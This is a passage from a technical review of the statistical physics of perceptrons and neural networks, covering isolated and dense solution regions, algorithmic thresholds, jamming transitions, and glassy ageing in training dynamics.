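The proof considers two nearby corners and does not need to estimate the total number of solutions. Each example can only remove solutions, so data sets that keep both corners tend to have more solutions in total, and the pair makes up a smaller share of them. An upper bound that treats the survival of both corners and the total number of solutions as independent therefore remains valid. Letting the number of examples be random makes this argument exact, because examples that exclude different sets of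 corners then occur independently.

### Algorithms that succeed anyway

Several simple algorithms find solutions quickly at substantial loads, which is surprising if nearly all solutions are isolated. Isolated solutions should be very hard to find, because a search that improves w step by step has no signal that it is approaching one. Simulated annealing does fail, with a running time that grows exponentially with N.

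Baldassi and colleagues list four heuristics that reach loads between about 0.69 and 0.75 in time almost proportional to the size of the data. Two are versions of message passing. The other two, SBPI and CP+R, are simpler, since they store a few discrete values and update them after each example.

Proven guarantees are much weaker. The best one at zero margin comes from an online algorithm by Jo and Lee. An online algorithm must fix the first weight after reading only the first input of every example, then the second weight after reading the second inputs, and so on, and it cannot revise earlier weights.

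| Method at zero margin | Load | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Roche's multistage majority vote | 0.005 | proof |
| Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm from discrepancy theory | 0.1 | proof |
| Jo and Lee's online algorithm | at least 0.327 | proof |
| Best possible online algorithm | below 0.367 | proof |
| Four fast heuristics | 0.69 to 0.75 | simulation |
| Best solvers reported | 0.75 to 0.77 | simulation |
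| Capacity | 0.833 | proof |

The optimal Lipschitz algorithm of Huang and colleagues should beat Jo and Lee's, but nobody has yet computed its threshold for binary weights.

### Rare, dense regions

Baldassi and colleagues explained the algorithms' success by showing that they find solutions that are not isolated. Starting from the algorithms' solutions, they flipped weights at random, one at a time, and kept only flips that led to another solution. These walks reached distances proportional to N, which is impossible from an isolated solution. The number of other solutions near the algorithms' solutions also grew exponentially with N.

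To find such solutions by calculation, Baldassi and colleagues defined a local entropy, which is the logarithm of 𝒩 divided by N, where 𝒩 is the number of solutions that differ from a reference solution in a fraction d of the weights. Ordinary replica calculations pick the reference at random and so almost always pick an isolated one. Their calculation instead picks each reference with probability proportional to 𝒩^y. Suppose 1,000 solutions have one neighbour each at distance d and a single solution has 100. With y = 0, the solution with 100 neighbours is picked about once in 1,000 draws. With y = 2, its 𝒩^y is 10,000 and the others' add up to 1,000, so it is picked 91% of the time.

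They increased y until only the densest regions remained. At every load below capacity, these regions contain exponentially many solutions, and close to their centres there are almost as many as there would be with no examples. With 1,000 weights, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to flip 10 of them, and the number of solutions at that distance is close to this on a logarithmic scale. The regions nevertheless contain an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. The October 2026 proof confirms that solutions with exponentially many others within δN flips are exponentially rare.

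The calculation also suggests a limit for algorithms. Up to a load of about 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance from the centre until it reaches the value for typical solutions. At 0.78 this rise breaks down, and at 0.79 the calculation gives no valid result for a range of distances. Baldassi and colleagues interpret this as the dense regions breaking away from a huge connected structure, which leaves them isolated and hard to find. This was a conjecture, and their equations, which assume equal overlaps, are unreliable at these loads.

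*Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2025) uses a different method and also finds a breakdown between 0.77 and 0.78. Separately, *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) obtains 0.7764 from a series of successive approximations. The second approximation gives the capacity, 0.8331, and later ones settle near 0.7764, which Stojnic conjectures to be the limit for efficient algorithms. This value is strikingly close to what the best solvers reach, but no one has proved a connection between it and what algorithms can do, and a better solver could still exceed it.

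An experiment gives more direct evidence that the dense regions matter. Baldassi and colleagues ran a random search that flips weights to increase the local entropy around w instead of reducing the number of violated examples. The search did not get trapped up to a load of at least 0.65, and its running time grew almost in proportion to problem size. Simulated annealing uses similar random flips but fails on the same problem, so the difference comes from the objective.

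Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at low loads some solutions form a connected cluster, and that a version of the majority algorithm finds solutions in it. Flipping one weight at a time, one can move within this cluster between solutions almost as far apart as any two points of the cube.

### Can an algorithm find an isolated solution?

Even when dense regions exist, algorithms could still find isolated solutions. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that no stable algorithm does so with probability above about 0.842, at any load and margin. An algorithm is stable if a very slight change in the data changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it outputs.

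Suppose a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s. If the data change slightly and the algorithm runs again, its new output stays close to the old one. So with probability about s, a small neighbourhood of the old output contains exactly one solution for the new data.

However, isolated solutions are fragile. Since flipping a single weight never leads to another solution, some example must have a slack close to zero, and a slight change to the data can break the solution. Any candidate in the neighbourhood therefore solves the new problem with probability at most about ½. This lets Gong and colleagues divide the neighbourhood into two parts that each have a fair chance of containing a solution.

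Nearby candidates have similar products with every example, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other part more likely. Both parts therefore contain a solution with probability at least 2s²/9. When both do, the neighbourhood has two solutions, which happens with probability at most 1 − s. Hence 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which gives s ≤ 0.842.

This bound does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time. A second theorem shows that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability approaching 1, its probability of finding an isolated one approaches 0. Together with the proof of freezing, this means that such algorithms return the rare solutions that are not isolated.

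In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Li and Schoenbach (2026) proved that an online algorithm's probability of finding an isolated solution goes to zero at every load and margin, even with unlimited memory and computing time. Their proof requires only that no other solution lie within slightly more than (ln N)⁴ flips, a much weaker form of isolation.

Li and Schoenbach's proof concerns the last few weights. Two solutions that share all the earlier weights can differ only in these few, so at most one of them can be isolated. An online algorithm must therefore get all of the last signs right, and it cannot revise them. The proof compares the algorithm with a procedure that chooses the sign for each remaining column of inputs as if that column were the next to arrive, and shows that this procedure rarely produces a unique solution.

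These theorems do not yet cover the best solvers. The four fast heuristics revise their weights many times, so they are not online in this sense. Kim and Roche's algorithm and algorithms that compute polynomials of fairly low degree in the data have been proved stable, and Gong and colleagues expect several others to be stable too. It is also not known whether efficient algorithms stop working at exactly the load where the well-connected regions disappear.

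### Counting paths in the symmetric perceptron

The symmetric binary perceptron is equivalent to a problem in fair division. Assign N people to two groups so that, for each of M measured traits, the totals of the two groups differ by at most κ√N. The weight of each person is +1 or −1 depending on the group. Swapping the groups turns one solution into another, so the average of all solutions is zero and there is no lean to correct for. Simple counting then gives the exact capacity, which mathematicians have proved:

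α_c = −ln 2 / ln P(κ)

where P(κ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −κ and κ.

In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, Barbier (2026) used this model to examine connectivity directly by counting chains of solutions, where each solution differs from the previous one in a tiny fraction of the weights (0.025% in his numerical work). A chain can extend far from its starting point, so its solutions cannot be isolated. Above a certain load, the calculation no longer yields any such chains.

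| κ | Capacity | Load where paths disappear | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 61% |
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 54% |
| 1.25 | 2.92 | 1.33 | 46% |

As the load approaches this limit, the products of the solutions along the paths lie farther from ±κ√N. Connected solutions are therefore also robust, since a small disturbance of the inputs breaks few of their constraints.

Barbier equates the disappearance of paths with the end of easy training, at least for local algorithms. An earlier study used a simpler kind of path, in which each step depends only on the one before. For κ = 1, local algorithms could sample these paths only up to a load of about 0.74, well below 0.98. Barbier's new limits are predictions, since he did not run an algorithm up to them. His calculation also restricts the shape of the paths by allowing general correlations only between 200 points on the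 chain, with 700 simple steps between each neighbouring pair.

At small κ, the capacity is far above what known algorithms are guaranteed to reach. For κ = 0.01, the capacity is 0.14. The best guarantee, from an algorithm by Bansal and Spencer, is proportional to κ², or about 0.0001 ignoring constant factors. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, report that no efficient algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than logarithmic factors, assuming that approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is hard, as cryptographers widely believe. The evidence of hardness is therefore stronger here than for the negative-margin perceptron, where the known limits apply only to particular classes of algorithms.

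### The same test with continuous weights

If algorithms depend on dense regions in general, the load at which these regions break up should also limit algorithms for continuous weights. In 2023, Baldassi and colleagues tested this on the negative-margin perceptron, which they compared with a binary perceptron at negative margin.

In both models, training methods tend to end up in wide, flat regions of solutions while these exist, and the local entropy stops rising steadily with distance at a load below capacity. The best algorithms for binary weights again fail at this load, whereas simple algorithms for continuous weights continued to find solutions beyond it, apparently up to capacity.

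The last part of that finding needs correcting. Later experiments by Annesi and colleagues showed that gradient descent stops clearly below the exact capacity. The break-up of the flat regions does not predict where it stops.

After the flat regions break up, an algorithm that misses the dense regions can find only isolated solutions if the weights are binary. Baldassi and colleagues found that if the weights are continuous, the remaining solutions have, all the way up to capacity, many others around them at every distance. They attribute this to the nested groups of solutions, which provide neighbours at all scales. A continuous weight vector that satisfies every example with a little slack can also always move slightly and still satisfy them all.

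Local entropy predicts where training fails in the binary perceptron only because nearly all the other solutions there are frozen, so the match near 0.77 doesn't show that it works in general. For continuous weights, which most neural networks use, a gap in the overlaps between solutions is a better candidate for predicting the limit of smooth algorithms.

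## Do networks with hidden layers jam in the same way?

A sceptic could say that the perceptron's rugged landscape is irrelevant to neural networks because physicists deliberately built it into the model. With continuous weights, it appears only at negative margins, which nobody would choose for a real classifier.

Hidden units make the problem non-convex even at zero margin. A hidden unit is a small perceptron between the inputs and the output, and the network combines the results of several of them. Suppose the output is the majority vote of three hidden units. For an example whose correct answer is +1, one set of weights gives the units products of 0.1, 0.1 and −2, and another gives −2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both sets get the example right because two of the three products are positive. Halfway between them, the products are −0.95, 0.1 and −0.95, so the majority is negative and the output is wrong.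 Rescaling each unit's weights to full length does not change any sign, so the arc between the two solutions also leaves the solution region.

The voting example also partly justifies the negative margin. A unit can be wrong about an example as long as the others outvote it, so the network can be right even when some units have negative products. A perceptron with a negative margin also allows negative products, but only up to a fixed limit, while the limit for a unit in the network depends on the other units.

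### Committee and parity machines

Non-convexity alone does not guarantee the perceptron's critical behaviour, so networks with hidden units need their own test. Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, divided N inputs into K equal groups and connected each group to its own hidden unit. Only the weights into the hidden units were trainable, and each unit's weights had a fixed length. The networks differed in how they combined the K products:

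- The parity machine multiplies them, so its answer depends on whether the number of negative products is even or odd.
- The soft committee passes each product through an S-shaped function, erf, and adds the results.
- The ReLU machine uses rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. It averages their outputs.

The examples were random, and the ReLU machine trained on only one class. Franz, Hwang and Urbani jammed the networks much as Franz and Parisi had jammed the perceptron, by lowering the margin until the quadratic hinge loss reached zero. At that point, weak forces and small slacks followed power laws with exponents of about 0.42 and 0.41 in all three machines, as in jammed spheres and the perceptron with a negative margin. In the soft committee and the ReLU machine, only very small slacks followed the expected law. Larger ones followed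 a different power law, so a less precise experiment could have suggested new exponents.

The parity and ReLU machines had one contact per weight at jamming, whatever the load. The soft committee had one contact per weight only above a certain load, about 1.75 according to the article and about 1.5 according to its supplement. Below that load it jammed with fewer contacts, like a perceptron with a positive margin.

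This difference depends on how a violated example can be repaired. In a parity machine with two hidden units, an example that needs two products of the same sign might have products of 1 and −1. Changing the sign of either product would repair it, and the two repairs are equally far away. Franz and colleagues show that the replica-symmetric description can hold up to jamming only if every violated example has a single nearest repair. The soft committee can meet this condition, but the parity and ReLU machines never do.

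Near jamming, the replica equations for these networks reduce to those of the perceptron, so the exponents match. This was not obvious, because each example constrains K products jointly instead of one, and the replica equations have K dimensions instead of one. Such equations often behave differently in different dimensions. Near jamming, however, the examples that matter lie very close to the edge of the allowed region. The edge looks flat at that scale, so only the distance to it affects the singular part of the solution.

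### The capacity with many hidden units

Annesi and colleagues calculated the capacity for the same layout at zero margin, with the number of hidden units going to infinity. The network's output sum then has very many small terms, so its distribution is Gaussian. The replica equations become those of the perceptron, except that in the terms that come from the examples, the correlation between two networks' output sums replaces the overlap between their weight vectors.

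With ReLU units, weights that overlap by 0.5 give output sums with a correlation of 0.43. When two sets of weights are nearly identical, the correlation is about 1.47 times as far below 1 as the overlap is. Small changes to the weights therefore alter the outputs more than in a perceptron, and the replica-symmetric capacity rises by the same factor, from 2 to 2.93. But the solutions split into groups at loads well below 2.93, and the exact capacity is lower than this estimate.

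| Hidden units | Symmetry breaks at load | Replica-symmetric capacity | Exact capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.72 | 2.934 | 2.650 |
| Erf | 1.72 | 2.451 | 2.373 |
| Tanh (another S-shaped function) | 1.75 | 2.356 | 2.305 |
| Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 1.81 | 2.424 | 2.384 |

A ReLU network with 1,000 weights can thus fit about 2,650 random examples, not the 2,934 that the simpler formula gives. The exact values assume full replica symmetry breaking and, like the perceptron's, have not been proved.

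Gradient descent falls short of capacity here too. Annesi and colleagues trained networks with 100 ReLU units and 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 weights on the cross-entropy loss for up to 100,000 passes through the data. The success rate dropped to zero clearly below a load of 2.65, and the drop became sharper as the number of weights grew. This suggests a hard region at zero margin. But the calculation assumes that each unit has far more inputs than the network has units, while each unit in these networks had only 10 to 40 inputs, which could explain some of the shortfall.

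### Deep networks on random labels

In practical networks, unlike these machines, every layer is trained and each unit usually receives signals from the whole layer before it. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2019), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues studied fully connected networks of this kind, most of them with two, three or five hidden layers of ReLU units. The inputs were random points on a sphere with random labels, and the loss was the quadratic hinge with a margin of +0.5. The weights could have any length, so any other positive margin would have been equivalent.

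They found the transition by starting with a network wide enough to fit all the examples and making it narrower until training failed. The number of parameters (weights and biases) at which this happened grew in proportion to the number of examples and hardly depended on the number of layers or inputs. For networks with about 8,000 parameters, training stopped reaching zero loss at a load between 2.8 and 2.9. Like the perceptron's gradient-descent threshold, this value depends on the training method, and it shifted slightly with the optimiser, batch size and step size.

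When the load crossed the threshold, the number of contacts per parameter jumped from 0 to about 0.75. A perceptron with a negative margin would have one contact per parameter. Geiger and colleagues explain the difference using the Hessian of the loss.

As in the perceptron, one part of the Hessian comes from the contacts. The other comes from the curvature of the network's output with respect to the weights, and only violated examples contribute to it. This second part is negative in every direction in the perceptron with a negative margin, but in a deep network it is negative in some directions and positive in others. For ReLU units and random labels, a symmetry argument suggests an even split. Reversing the signs of all the labels and of the last layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged, so neither sign of curvature should dominate.

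Contacts therefore need to block only about half the directions. The kinks in the ReLU function block another 21% to 25%, which lowers the minimum to about one contact for every four parameters. The measured value of 0.75 is well above this minimum.

Ellipses behave in a similar way. If a sphere touching another one moves sideways, the distance between their centres always grows, so contacts must block every direction. But turning an ellipse can free its neighbours or press on them, so packings of ellipses jam with fewer contacts than degrees of freedom.

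Near the transition, the contact part of the Hessian had the expected shape, with a spike of flat directions separated by a gap from a continuous band of positive curvatures. The part that comes from the network's output spread out the spike. In the ReLU networks, about 10% of the curvatures were still negative at the end of training, either because kinks held the weights in place or because training had not yet reached a minimum. Tanh networks have no kinks, and one had only 6 negative curvatures out of 2,232 after 100 million steps.

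The same counting shows why large networks do not get stuck. A minimum with positive loss needs at least one violated example for every four parameters, so none can exist if the network has more than four parameters per training example. This reasoning depends on the unproved claim about negative directions. It also fails if the initial weights keep signals from passing through the layers, because most parameters then have no effect on the output. The load it guarantees is well below the transition, since training succeeded up to a load about 11 times higher.

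### Different exponents

Geiger and colleagues found power laws for slacks and forces that extend over about two decades, but with exponents unlike those of spheres.

| System | Contacts per weight | Force exponent θ | Slack exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres and negative-margin perceptron | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Parity and ReLU machines | 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Deep ReLU networks, random labels | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

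Deep networks with tanh units had exponents of about 0.2 for forces and 0.16 for slacks. The exponents therefore depend on the type of hidden unit, unlike in the machines with separate input groups. They also violate the relation γ = 1/(2 + θ), which would require a slack exponent of 0.43 for the deep ReLU networks.

Both groups published their first results in September 2018, and each remarked on the disagreement. Franz and colleagues suggested comparing the deep networks with the cases that jam with too few contacts, which are the perceptron at a positive margin and the soft committee at low load. That comparison explains the missing contacts but not the power laws, because the small slacks of a perceptron at a positive margin are spread evenly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no theory that explains their exponents, but they inferred from the power laws that networks near the transition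 may learn in avalanches, with many examples changing from violated to satisfied at once. They had not yet observed this.

### Real images instead of random labels

Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment with MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and asked the networks to separate even digits from odd ones. To keep the first layer small, they reduced each picture to the ten numbers that capture the most variation. The number of contacts again jumped at the transition, this time to about 0.5 per parameter, and the slack exponent was about 0.25.

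The location of the transition changed much more. The networks needed far fewer parameters to fit images than to fit random labels, and the number of parameters needed grew more slowly than the number of images and might even level off. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, used the same ten numbers per image and networks with six hidden layers. They put the transition for 60,000 images at about 0.18 weights per image, or a load of about 5.6, which is twice the load at which the networks of Geiger and colleagues stopped fitting random labels.

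A network that learns the rule behind the labels can fit many further images without storing each label, whereas random labels must be stored individually. With structured data, then, the load alone does not determine whether training succeeds, and the perceptron's capacity formulas do not carry over. If a network can represent the rule exactly, there is no limit to the number of examples it can fit. Franz and colleagues point out that training could still jam in states that memorise examples without finding the rule, and they expect the usual exponents there.

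### Hinge loss against cross-entropy

Most practitioners train with cross-entropy, but the evidence suggests that using the quadratic hinge instead is harmless. Geiger and colleagues found very similar transitions with the two losses when they trained networks on random labels. They also replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss in a leading image classifier of the time, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of photographs. The error rate on new pictures was 3.72% with cross-entropy and 3.61%, 3.65% and 3.82% in three runs with the hinge.

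Cross-entropy makes the transition harder to study because it reaches zero only if the weights grow without limit. A large network therefore never finishes training, and any stopping point the experimenter chooses blurs the transition.

### Test error at the transition

The transition also affects how well a network classifies new images. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (2019), Spigler, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and varied the width. As the number of parameters grew, the error on new images first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the transition and slowly fell again. When they plotted the error against the number of parameters divided by its value at the transition, the peaks for training sets of different sizes lined up.

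The peak disappeared when they used the lowest test error reached during training, as if they had stopped each run at the best moment. Near the transition, a network can only just fit its training set, and late training worsens its performance on new data. Much smaller or larger networks lose little by training to the end. In later work, the group traced the peak to the size of the network's output function, which grows without limit at the transition. They attributed the slow improvement beyond the transition to shrinking differences between networks trained from different random starts. Averaging several networks removes much of this variation, and the averaged networks performed best near the transition.

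The perceptron does not predict well how test error changes as deep networks grow. Its test error also peaks, but it eventually rises again as more weights are added, while the deep networks' test error kept falling.

Adding hidden units to the fully connected networks in these experiments adds weights and so lowers the load for the same data, whereas in a committee machine with a fixed number of inputs it divides the same weights into smaller groups and leaves the load unchanged. Practitioners usually work at loads far below the transition, which corresponds to the easy part of the perceptron's satisfiable phase.

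### Ageing in small and large networks

Choromanska and colleagues (2015) proposed that training a deep network resembles the relaxation of a spherical spin glass, which gets stuck in the highest and most numerous minima. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) tested this by measuring how far a network's weights move in a time t after it has trained for a time t_w.

They trained four networks, from a single hidden layer of 10,000 units to ResNet18, an image classifier with about 20 million weights. As the loss fell, the weights slowed down with age, as in a spin glass. This ageing stopped once the loss came close to zero. The weights then moved at random under the noise of stochastic gradient descent, and their motion depended on age only through changes in the strength of the noise. In the spin glass, ageing continues and the energy stays well above its lowest value.

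Climbing over barriers cannot explain the slowdown, because it would take far longer than these runs lasted. The single-layer network also aged, although earlier theoretical work indicates that wide enough networks of this kind have no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

When they cut the single layer from 10,000 units to 10 and trained on CIFAR-10, the loss no longer reached zero. The weights evolved much like a spin glass, with ageing that did not stop. They conjectured a transition between an easy phase for large networks and a glassy phase for small ones. *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (2022) supports the existence of the glassy phase. In small networks, the characteristic time grew more slowly than the age, following a power law whose exponent was the same for different architectures with equal numbers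 of parameters.

### Connected low-loss regions

Other evidence suggests that the bottom of a large network's loss landscape is not rugged. Baity-Jesi and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Bruna, who joined pairs of solutions by paths along which the loss rose only a little, and less in larger networks. They also cite experiments by Sagun and colleagues in which the loss stayed constant along the straight line between two sets of weights at the bottom, which would not happen if the landscape consisted of isolated valleys.

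These findings count against treating large networks as glasses, but they do not contradict the perceptron model. At low loads, almost all of the perceptron's solutions at a negative margin also form one connected, star-shaped set, and the glassy grouping appears only nearer to capacity. Equally well-connected solutions in networks close to their transition would contradict the model, but the experiments that Baity-Jesi and colleagues cite do not test that case.

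### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

Kerr Winter and Janssen (revised 2025) trained about 10,000 networks and looked for the standard signs of a glass. They added random noise to gradient descent and adjusted its strength to act as temperature. The networks did not slow down enormously on cooling, as a glass-forming liquid does, or show caging, in which particles rattle among their neighbours before escaping. In small networks, the time for the weights to move a given amount grew as the temperature fell but levelled off at a finite value. In large networks, it grew only in inverse proportion to the temperature, as it would for weights moving randomly on a flat surface.

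Ageing did appear at low temperatures, but only in small networks and in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Practitioners often use such a penalty, and it removes the flat regions of zero loss, so it could make ordinary training glassy. There is little evidence for this, because the penalised networks in the ageing test were themselves small, and Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw no significant change when they added a penalty to their large networks. Kerr Winter and Janssen also varied the age by a factor of only 7.5, too little to measure an ageing law.

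Hertz and Tyrcha (2024), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, found closer agreement with the perceptron. They trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units also receive their own earlier outputs, to predict the next chord in Bach's chorales. The time needed to reach a given small loss grew as 1/(w − w_c), where w is the number of units per layer. Below the critical width w_c, no amount of training reached that loss. Small networks aged in the same way as certain spin glasses, but in large networks this pattern broke down as the loss approached its final value.

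Depth reduced the number of parameters needed in this case, unlike in the fully connected networks of Geiger and colleagues. To reach a loss of 0.01 bits per output, the networks needed about 20,900 parameters with one hidden layer, 18,100 with two and 15,000 with five. These figures are extrapolated to infinite training time, so they are less certain than their precision suggests.

Both recent studies found that small networks age and that large ones stop ageing or never start. Their results on slowing down differ because they tested it differently. Kerr Winter and Janssen lowered the temperature at a fixed network size, whereas Hertz and Tyrcha reduced the width until the network could barely fit its data. The perceptron's training time diverges as the load approaches the gradient-descent threshold, so Hertz and Tyrcha's experiment with the chorales is the more direct test of the analogy.
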